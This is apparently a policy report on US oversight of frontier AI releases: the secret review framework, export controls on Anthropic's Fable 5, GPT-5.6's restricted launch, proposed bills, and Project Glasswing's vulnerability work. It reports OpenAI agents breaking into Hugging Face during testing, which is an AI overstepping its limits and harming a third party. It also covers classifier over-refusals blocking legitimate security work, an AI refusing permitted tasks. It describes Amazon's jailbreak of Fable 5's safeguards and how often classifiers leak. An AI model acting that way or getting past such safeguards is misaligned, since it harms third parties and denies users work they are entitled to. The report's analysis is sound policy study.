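The next day, officials went through the framework with AI companies at the White House. Those present included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Forlini could not establish whether they had seen a draft or the final version, though an official had described the framework as final in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Developers of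 open-source models were largely left out of the preview, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

The fullest account of the framework's contents is Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, which relies partly on an unnamed source familiar with the briefing. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, but the source said neither condition was clearly defined. Officials from several agencies would run the review. They reportedly asked companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, which makes the results more relevant to the released version but leaves less time to change it.

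During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the developer's own employees would have limited use of it. If that is right, the framework goes beyond the published order in at least one respect. Companies use unreleased models for their own work, sometimes with bad results. An unreleased OpenAI model was involved when the company's agents broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, during testing. A limit on internal use could prevent some accidents of this kind, but developers would give up more by volunteering a model.

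The reported exclusion of open-weight models is harder to defend on security grounds. A government can ask a company to restrict a closed model after release, but nobody can recall files that people have already downloaded, so testing before release matters more for open-weight models. Chinese developers would probably not volunteer their models to the NSA, which may be one reason for the exclusion, but American open-weight developers might well have taken part. Nolan found that even the American developers weren't sure whether they could submit a model. Some saw an advantage in avoiding the review, while others worried that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval.

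The NSA wants broader access than the framework seems to provide. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The agency can download open-weight models once they are public. For closed models, "access" could mean using a company's ordinary service, running a copy on government computers, or using the model to test classified networks. Kosiba did not say whether any developer had given the NSA an unreleased model, and Defense One could not confirm that the programme was fully operating.

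The framework was still secret on 10 September, as CBS News reported, and on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it. One unknown was whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could matter a good deal for evidence about hacking, because the British institute, which publishes some of the most detailed test results, would lose its chance to test American models early.

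### Arguments over secrecy and compulsion

Critics on the left and right have asked the White House to publish the framework, and several senators have written to the administration for information. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to regulating such an important technology through rules that were secret and voluntary. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook meant to protect the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it.

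Forlini wrote that it was unclear whether the administration had national security reasons for secrecy or did not want outside experts' input. There is a good case for keeping the benchmark itself classified. Developers could train a model on published test tasks, and a list of what the NSA considers dangerous might help an attacker. But this doesn't justify hiding who takes part, how officials choose trusted partners, or what a company can do if it disagrees with a decision, because the administration could publish all of that without revealing any test questions.

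Other critics think the review is already compulsory in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner, who also wrote the October list of questions, makes this argument most fully. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to take Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market, and two weeks later OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner argues that every developer now knows what might happen if it refuses. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, had already suggested in June that the action against Fable 5 might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

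OpenAI's public statement is good evidence that the government's request changed the launch, but weaker evidence that OpenAI feared export controls, since a company that sells to federal agencies has other reasons to cooperate. Google had also given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it in July, and Forlini reports no threat in that case. Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He objects mainly to the lack of limits, which could let an administration secretly favour a political ally when choosing trusted partners, or hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's.

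Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also fears licensing by stealth, and expects something more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's policy. He would probably disagree with Conner's remedy, which is for Congress to give the president temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure and court review. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argued in May that companies could simply give CAISI access to models with materially new abilities a few weeks before release. This would need no new law, and the institute warned that any regulatory choke point would eventually become a tool of political power.

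The voluntary approach has practical advantages. CAISI could redraft its agreements within months as models and priorities changed, while Congress rarely changes a statute that quickly. BGR called the order's framework a workable starting point. The approach works best when a company wants the government's help and has little to lose by waiting. It protects much less against a company that is short of money or behind its competitors, and such a company may have the strongest reasons to skip a test.

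### How the bills would change enforcement

Three proposals compared in Transformer's December article *The strongest AI bills yet* would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December.

| Measure | Outside check | Power to stop a model | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June order | Voluntary government review | None in the order | In force, with an unpublished framework |
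| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers for the largest developers (July text) | Temporary emergency orders (July text) | In the House, since revised |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Refusal of approval | Senate proposal |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Emergency authority | Discussion draft |

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed public text. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the bill had six sponsors, including Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, when it went to two House committees on 23 July. The details below come from the July version, which Trahan has since revised.

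The bill covers models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and it sets more duties for larger developers. Every developer of such a model would have to publish a report on its abilities and risks when deploying it. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish and follow a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and more than $10 billion in AI spending would need a licensed private verifier with access to its unredacted records at any time. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office gives the penalty as up to $1 million per violation per day, so a year-long violation could cost $365 million.

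The verifier would judge whether a company had reduced its risks enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard may be less strict than it sounds. If verifiers multiplied the probability of damage by its size, a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $100 billion in damage would pass as long as its expected benefits exceeded $100 million, which a successful commercial model could easily achieve.

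Most AI-enabled crime might also fall outside the bill's definition of catastrophic risk. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Criminals who used a model to steal $2 million from each of 600 companies would take $1.2 billion in total, but if each theft counted as a separate incident, none would come close to the threshold. An attack that shut down hospitals or a power grid could meet it. The definitions section has no entry for "cyber weapon", so a court might have to decide whether an ordinary exploit is one.

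The regulator could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. Raising it would exempt developers whose models no longer posed an unusual risk. But if better training methods let someone build a model below the threshold that could hack just as well, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

If a verifier found that a catastrophic risk was imminent, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary. The secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use with a provisional order lasting 45 days, followed by a final order lasting 90 days. Renewing the final order would require a new finding. A developer that defied an order could face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful defiance would be a crime. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

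The bill would also limit the government by making this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That answers part of Conner's objection to unchecked power, although an administration might still cite another law and a different reason, such as keeping a model away from foreign users. The bill doesn't require approval before release, so the verifier and the secretary would have to spot the danger in an open-weight model while the developer still had the only copy.

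The July text would have prevented states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as auditing and incident reporting, and it targeted existing safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to this in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, and also to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. According to Transformer, none of the three bills would now override stronger state laws, but the revised FRONTIER Act still sets no binding federal safety standards.

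The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, including break-ins like those during the summer's tests. The plan in the sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), includes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The sponsors were still asking for advice on the text when they published the outline on 19 November. Transformer reported that most of the measures would take 18 months to start. If models' hacking abilities doubled every 4.7 months, they would double almost four times before then.

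Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could be paid by the companies they evaluate, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator that wants to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. Anthropic, which had two models taken off the market in June, would benefit from a high bar for blocking releases.

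Supporters of private verifiers think these organisations can adapt faster than regulators. In a collection of statements published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of the AI policy group Fathom argued for a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes. The July text would make verifiers somewhat accountable, since they could lose their licences if models they had approved turned out to be unsafe. But the market barely exists yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on another proposed framework, suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent while there are only about five leading developers.

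Either system would need enough staff to run it. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July bill creates the official in charge in a single line of its definitions, and gives that official 180 days to write the main rules. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a compulsory test before release would be effective only if CAISI can keep up with new models. Under the FRONTIER Act, companies could release models unless someone intervened, so a regulator that fell behind would let dangerous ones through. Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, an overworked regulator would either delay safe models, including ones that defenders need, or approve models without testing them properly.

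## What happened when the US government stopped or slowed a release?

In June 2026 the US government twice kept frontier models from the public without a new law. It first imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said that Anthropic had notified officials several times before the launch and that they had not objected.

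Relations between the administration and Anthropic were poor, though. Earlier in the year the administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company tried to bar the Pentagon from using them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. More recently, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), officials had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos and were aggrieved when Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The NSA was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, so the jailbreak may have given some officials a reason to do what they already wanted.

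On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials, and then Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had already told Anthropic about the finding. Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, including models from other developers. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

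Accounts of 12 June differ. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who advises the administration on AI, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and described the problem only as a "national security threat". Both versions could be true, since Amodei argued that the jailbreak was narrow, and the models were still running when the 90 minutes ended. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. nobody could use either model.

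Lutnick lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June he restored access to Mythos 5 for certain trusted partners, more than 100 American institutions according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards, presumably because officials could check a list of institutions but not the general public.

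### How a nationality rule shut out everyone

Lutnick's order was an *"is informed" letter*, a private notice from the Commerce Department that a company needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to American sellers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about specific customers. The letter to Anthropic instead covered every foreign national in the world.

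*U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* (Cyber Security News, 2026) identifies two legal bases for the controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate export regulation lets the department require a licence for a product if there is an unacceptable risk that a foreign military intelligence service will use it.

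Under American export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export (a *deemed export*) even if that person is in the United States. Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have been enough, because the rule also covered people such as a German engineer working in California and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that the rule could also reach the many people who use a model through other companies' software without logging in to the model itself. Anthropic turned the models off for everybody because it had no reliable way to check even its direct users' nationality in real time, and Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties.

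The department may not have had the power to do this. People who use Fable 5 over the internet receive its answers, while the model stays on a server. Export specialists told Reuters, in Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), that the regulations do not control this kind of remote access. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also describes the order as stretching laws on transferring technology to cover merely using it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground" and might also conflict with the First Amendment, because courts have treated published code as speech.

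Anthropic could have argued that its customers had never received an export. Instead, it complied within five hours and negotiated, which left the legal question open. A company that faces criminal penalties and is preparing to go public has strong reasons to comply rather than wait for a judge to rule, so even a legally weak order can work for a while.

### What the letter left unknown

Anthropic and reporters who obtained copies told the public about the letter. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get the models, but gave no reason for thinking so, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times.

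*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) sets out twelve questions that four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick on 18 June. They asked for the facts behind the military-intelligence risk, the tests that supported the decision, and which bodies had run them. They also asked who would decide when Fable 5 could return, by what criteria, and whether the department had judged other companies' models by the same standard. They read the 2018 Act as requiring consultation and public notice before the department controls an emerging technology, and asked whether it had done both. Without those answers, another developer could hardly tell whether its own next model was at risk.

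Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, which would help explain the speed of the order. But Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Nolan reports that an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access in its talks with the company. The Washington Examiner later gave Chinese-linked access to Mythos as the reason for the controls, but added no evidence.

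### The argument over Amazon's jailbreak

Most of what the public knows about Amazon's findings comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in playing them down. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

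This has some outside support. Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, who told Axios that the government's reaction was "way out of line" with the findings. She added that defenders need AI models to help them in exactly this way. Her view is weaker evidence than a published test by a government body would be, because Anthropic chose her to read the report. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls, but most had probably not read the report.

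If Anthropic's tests are right, they weaken the stated reason for the controls, because Chinese military intelligence can already get the same ability from a Chinese model without Fable 5.

The officials' better argument was that a small bypass might lead to a bigger one. Fable 5 has the hacking ability of Mythos 5 behind its safeguards, and Anthropic's comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers got out of it. A more determined attacker might have got further. An administration official told Axios that no other model on the market reached the level of Mythos, so in the government's view the weaker models were irrelevant. Anthropic itself wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak. An official with a few hours to decide could reasonably have asked for a pause.

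The problem with this argument is that it applied equally on 9 June, and it applies to every capable model whose developer relies on safeguards. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. That same month, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST (part of Lutnick's own department), published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. Strictly enforced, the officials' demand would have kept Fable 5 offline permanently, but they eventually accepted much less.

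### A better filter and more false refusals

To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that blocks requests or answers that look dangerous. Anthropic says the classifier stops Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. If 1% of attempts got through, independently of one another, an attacker who tried a hundred times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic adds that the answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and a hundred attempts would give its monitoring many chances to detect the attacker.

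But when the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models it says could find the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic is right, the new filter probably made little difference to what an attacker could learn from this technique, and its main benefit may have been to reassure officials.

According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's account is accurate, this is awkward for the government, because the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that had just led the department to stop the model. CAISI's finding would be more convincing if it included how many attacks were tried and how many worked.

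The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through, and this *safety margin* was much larger than for any earlier model. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase in false refusals, but even a small increase can affect many people. Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and a stricter classifier blocks 2% of harmless requests instead of 1%. In a million requests, it would block about 10,000 more harmless ones, although only 100 of the million would come from attackers.

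Much of this burden falls on defenders, because their work looks like an attacker's. Anthropic lists penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission) and exploit development among the things Fable 5 should refuse, though it acknowledges that security professionals do both every day. When Resilient Cyber's writer was researching an article on jailbreaks, Fable 5's classifier blocked a question about the recent literature and handed it to Opus 4.8. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* expected the June changes to make defensive work even harder. A refusal matters little when Opus 4.8 can do the job, but when only the stronger model would find a flaw, each day lost delays the patch.

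Anthropic also made promises. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Lutnick's letter of 30 June mentions three: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. In its own longer list, Anthropic offers officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier and to their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this extends testing the company had been doing with the government for nearly two years, so it is hard to say how much the shutdown added.

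Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls but wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

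### Grading a jailbreak

Part of the trouble in June was that Anthropic and the government had no shared way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic has since proposed one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The assessor adds up a jailbreak's scores on four criteria to set its level, which reviewers can raise but not lower.

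| Criterion | What it measures | Amazon's jailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | How far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | None, if Anthropic's tests are right |
| Breadth | How many different targets or kinds of attack it works on | Probably above zero, since it worked on several flaws |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill it takes to turn it into an attack | Hard to judge from the public accounts |
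| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get hold of it | Low if only Amazon had found it, higher if a Chinese-linked group had used it |

A jailbreak with zero capability gain gets CJS-0, the lowest rating, regardless of the other criteria. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would therefore get CJS-0. Mitchell (2026) writes in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that a publicly shared prompt that switches off safeguards across many kinds of attack would get CJS-4, the highest rating.

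A jailbreak's capability gain depends on when it is assessed. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before then would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This approach is sensible, and it would spare governments from recalling a model over something that free tools can do. But a developer can also use it to get its own jailbreaks graded as harmless by showing that a competitor's model helps attackers just as much.

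The scale alone would not have settled the June dispute. Officials worried about what the bypass implied for the rest of Fable 5's safeguards, while the scale mostly measures what a jailbreak has already unlocked. It allows a higher grade when a jailbreak combines with other known weaknesses, which partly addresses that worry. The bigger problem is that the zero for capability gain comes from Anthropic's tests of its own product. If CAISI had scored capability gain even slightly higher, the other three criteria would have counted.

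Resilient Cyber similarly objects to companies maintaining the scale that others use to judge their models, though its writer is a founding member of a competing project. It also criticizes the scale for ignoring where a model runs. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that controls a company's production systems than in a customer-service chatbot.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

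OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, met White House officials in early June. The White House offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy then asked OpenAI to release the model only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. The aim was to let intelligence agencies identify threats before criminals or hostile governments got access, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026).

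The preview opened on 26 June to around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the launch, but not that the limits would be this tight. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, including cyber defenders. OpenAI said it was going along with the government's request as the quickest route to a wide release.

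OpenAI rated the model below its "Critical" danger level. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own. It roughly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, though, while using about a third as many output tokens. The government's request to OpenAI fits what an administration official had told Axios two weeks earlier, that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government. It also weakens the suspicion that officials had acted against Anthropic only because of its quarrel with the Pentagon, although Anthropic got an order backed by criminal penalties rather than a request.

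CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given OpenAI permission for the release. A White House official denied this, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decided timing and scope. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had also called its limits voluntary. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) dates the general release to 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

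The White House's denial may be legally correct, but if officials say they have made no decision, a developer has nothing to challenge in court, whereas it could challenge a refusal.

### Enforcement, cost and benefit

Both interventions show that the US government can quickly stop an American company from offering a model. This was possible because the companies controlled the servers running the models, so it would not have worked on an open-weight model. Lutnick also could not have ordered a Chinese developer to switch off a model in China.

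The recall was the more expensive of the two. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and many had begun to build it into their work. Spencer Fane notes that under many contracts, customers get a refund for short outages and can cancel after long ones, but the 18-day shutdown fell between the two. Anthropic warned investors that similar action could seriously harm its reputation, according to *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters article in Business Standard. The article includes no estimate of what the June shutdown cost.

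Some defenders also lost access. About 200 organisations had been using Mythos through Glasswing, and only American institutions regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. The order did not cover Anthropic's other models, so defenders could presumably use Mythos Preview instead, which limits the damage.

Foreign governments took the shutdown as a warning. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK were using Fable 5 when it became unavailable, and several French politicians argued that a country relying on someone else's AI could lose access overnight. If allies respond by moving to models that the US cannot restrict, later American controls will reach fewer people. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might become less open with the government about their models. Outside researchers could also become less open,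 because they now know that reporting a jailbreak may lead to a shutdown.

Holding GPT-5.6 back caused much less disruption, because nobody lost a service they were already using and OpenAI's older models stayed available. If officials are going to intervene, it is better to do so before a launch, when they can ask for a fix without breaking anyone's software.

There is little evidence of benefit in either case. Anthropic improved a filter and promised closer cooperation, and CAISI got more time with GPT-5.6, but Axios reported no flaw that the extra testing had uncovered. Showing that the Fable 5 shutdown prevented harm would require evidence that attackers were using the jailbreak, or were about to, and that weaker models would not have been just as useful to them. Anthropic may have had some of that evidence. It keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, so it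 could have searched the records from 9 to 12 June for anyone else using Amazon's technique. It did not report the results of any such search when it restored the model.

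## How much time does holding a model back give defenders?

Holding back a model protects software only if someone fixes the software's flaws in the meantime. The June shutdown of Fable 5 cut off most defenders as well as any attackers. Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders Mythos Preview first, is the best-documented case of staged access so far.

### Who got Mythos Preview first

The project started with eleven named partners besides Anthropic. They were four large technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services), three makers of chips or network equipment (Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco), two security firms (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many partners had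 already been using the model for several weeks when Anthropic announced it.

Partners could use the model to look for flaws in source code, test finished programs without seeing the code, secure individual devices and try to break into their own systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, enough for about 5,000 searches as large as the one that found the OpenBSD flaw. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens the model read and $125 per million it wrote. They were expected to share what they learned where they could.

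On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says each had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access, and that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic declined to name the new organisations, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access.

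### What the partners found and fixed

The clearest results come from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Its Firefox 150 release alone fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rates 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla's April releases together fixed 423 security bugs from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code.

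Mozilla could move this fast partly because it had built a *harness* months earlier. A harness is software that directs a model to the code it should examine and lets it write and run test cases, which filter out bugs that don't reproduce. Mozilla had also connected the harness to its ordinary process for removing duplicates, assigning bugs to engineers and shipping fixes. When Mythos Preview arrived, Mozilla only had to swap the model.

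Mozilla rates bugs by the kind of crash they cause and generally doesn't build exploits to check what an attacker could do with them, so a high rating doesn't mean an attacker could have used that flaw to take over someone's computer. Firefox also runs each site's code in a sandbox, so an attacker usually has to combine several flaws. The harness logs showed many attempts to escape the sandbox by a route that human researchers had used before, but all failed because Mozilla had since redesigned that part of the browser.

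Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for millions of websites and applications, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company searched more than fifty of its code repositories and fixed the flaws "where action was needed", but doesn't give the number of fixes. Cloudflare also let the model write patches, a few of which fixed the original bug but quietly broke something else. Several security teams told Cloudflare they now aim to install a patch within two hours of a flaw's publication. Cloudflare points out that if tests for this kind of breakage take a day, teams can't meet that target without skipping them.

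The totals have grown a lot since May, when Anthropic reported more than 10,000 serious flaws across all partners. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities between April and July, plus 5,500 from Anthropic's own scanning up to October. More than 33,000 were rated high or critical. The data came from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Anthropic has not published a matching total for how many flaws have been fixed.

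Outsiders can't easily tell how many flaws the partners have fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco patch their own software without reporting it to Anthropic's public ledger, which covers only open-source projects. On 2 November the ledger listed 217 of 37,966 findings as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The partners have probably fixed a much larger share, because they own the code and pay people to maintain it. Anthropic gave some indirect support for this in May, when it reported that Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained over five times as many patches as usual and that business customers had used a public model, Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

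Still, on 8 October Anthropic (2026) wrote of Glasswing that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

### A 30-day head start, worked through

To illustrate how much a head start can help, suppose that maintainers take 14 days to fix a flaw, that most organisations install the patch 45 days later, and that attackers can exploit the flaw as soon as they get an equally good model. If defenders find and report the flaw on day 0, most systems are safe from it by day 59.

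| Case | Defenders report the flaw | Most systems patched | Attackers get the ability | Exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone gets the model at once | Day 0 | Day 59 | Day 0 | 59 days |
| Defenders get a 30-day head start | Day 0 | Day 59 | Day 30 | 29 days |
| Same, but attackers get an equal model elsewhere | Day 0 | Day 59 | Day 10 | 49 days |
| Only officials have the model for 30 days, and they report nothing | Day 30 | Day 89 | Day 30 | 59 days |

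In the last case the delay moves both dates by 30 days and achieves nothing.

The second case assumes that defenders report the flaw on the first day. If they didn't find it until day 25, most systems wouldn't have the patch until day 84, and the exposure would last 54 days. A company with a harness like Mozilla's could start almost immediately, while one starting from nothing might spend most of the 30 days getting ready.

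The 14 days match the average for the serious flaws Mythos Preview found, but the 45 days, taken from the disclosure convention, may be too short. With Moody's median of 87 days instead, the repair takes 101 days in total, and a 30-day head start leaves 71 days of exposure.

Attackers may also learn about the flaw from the patch. In the example, maintainers publish the patch on day 14, so an attacker who uses an older model to work out the exploit by day 20 has 39 days to use it. Holding the new model back for longer wouldn't shorten that period, because this attacker doesn't need the new model.

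### Did attackers already have the ability?

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview. In the example, that would have been just enough time to close a flaw reported on the first day, but with the 87-day figure it would have been 38 days too short. The head start may have been longer than 63 days, because Fable 5 had safeguards and its release didn't give attackers the full ability. But several researchers argued that older public models could already do much of what Mythos Preview did. If so, there was hardly any head start.

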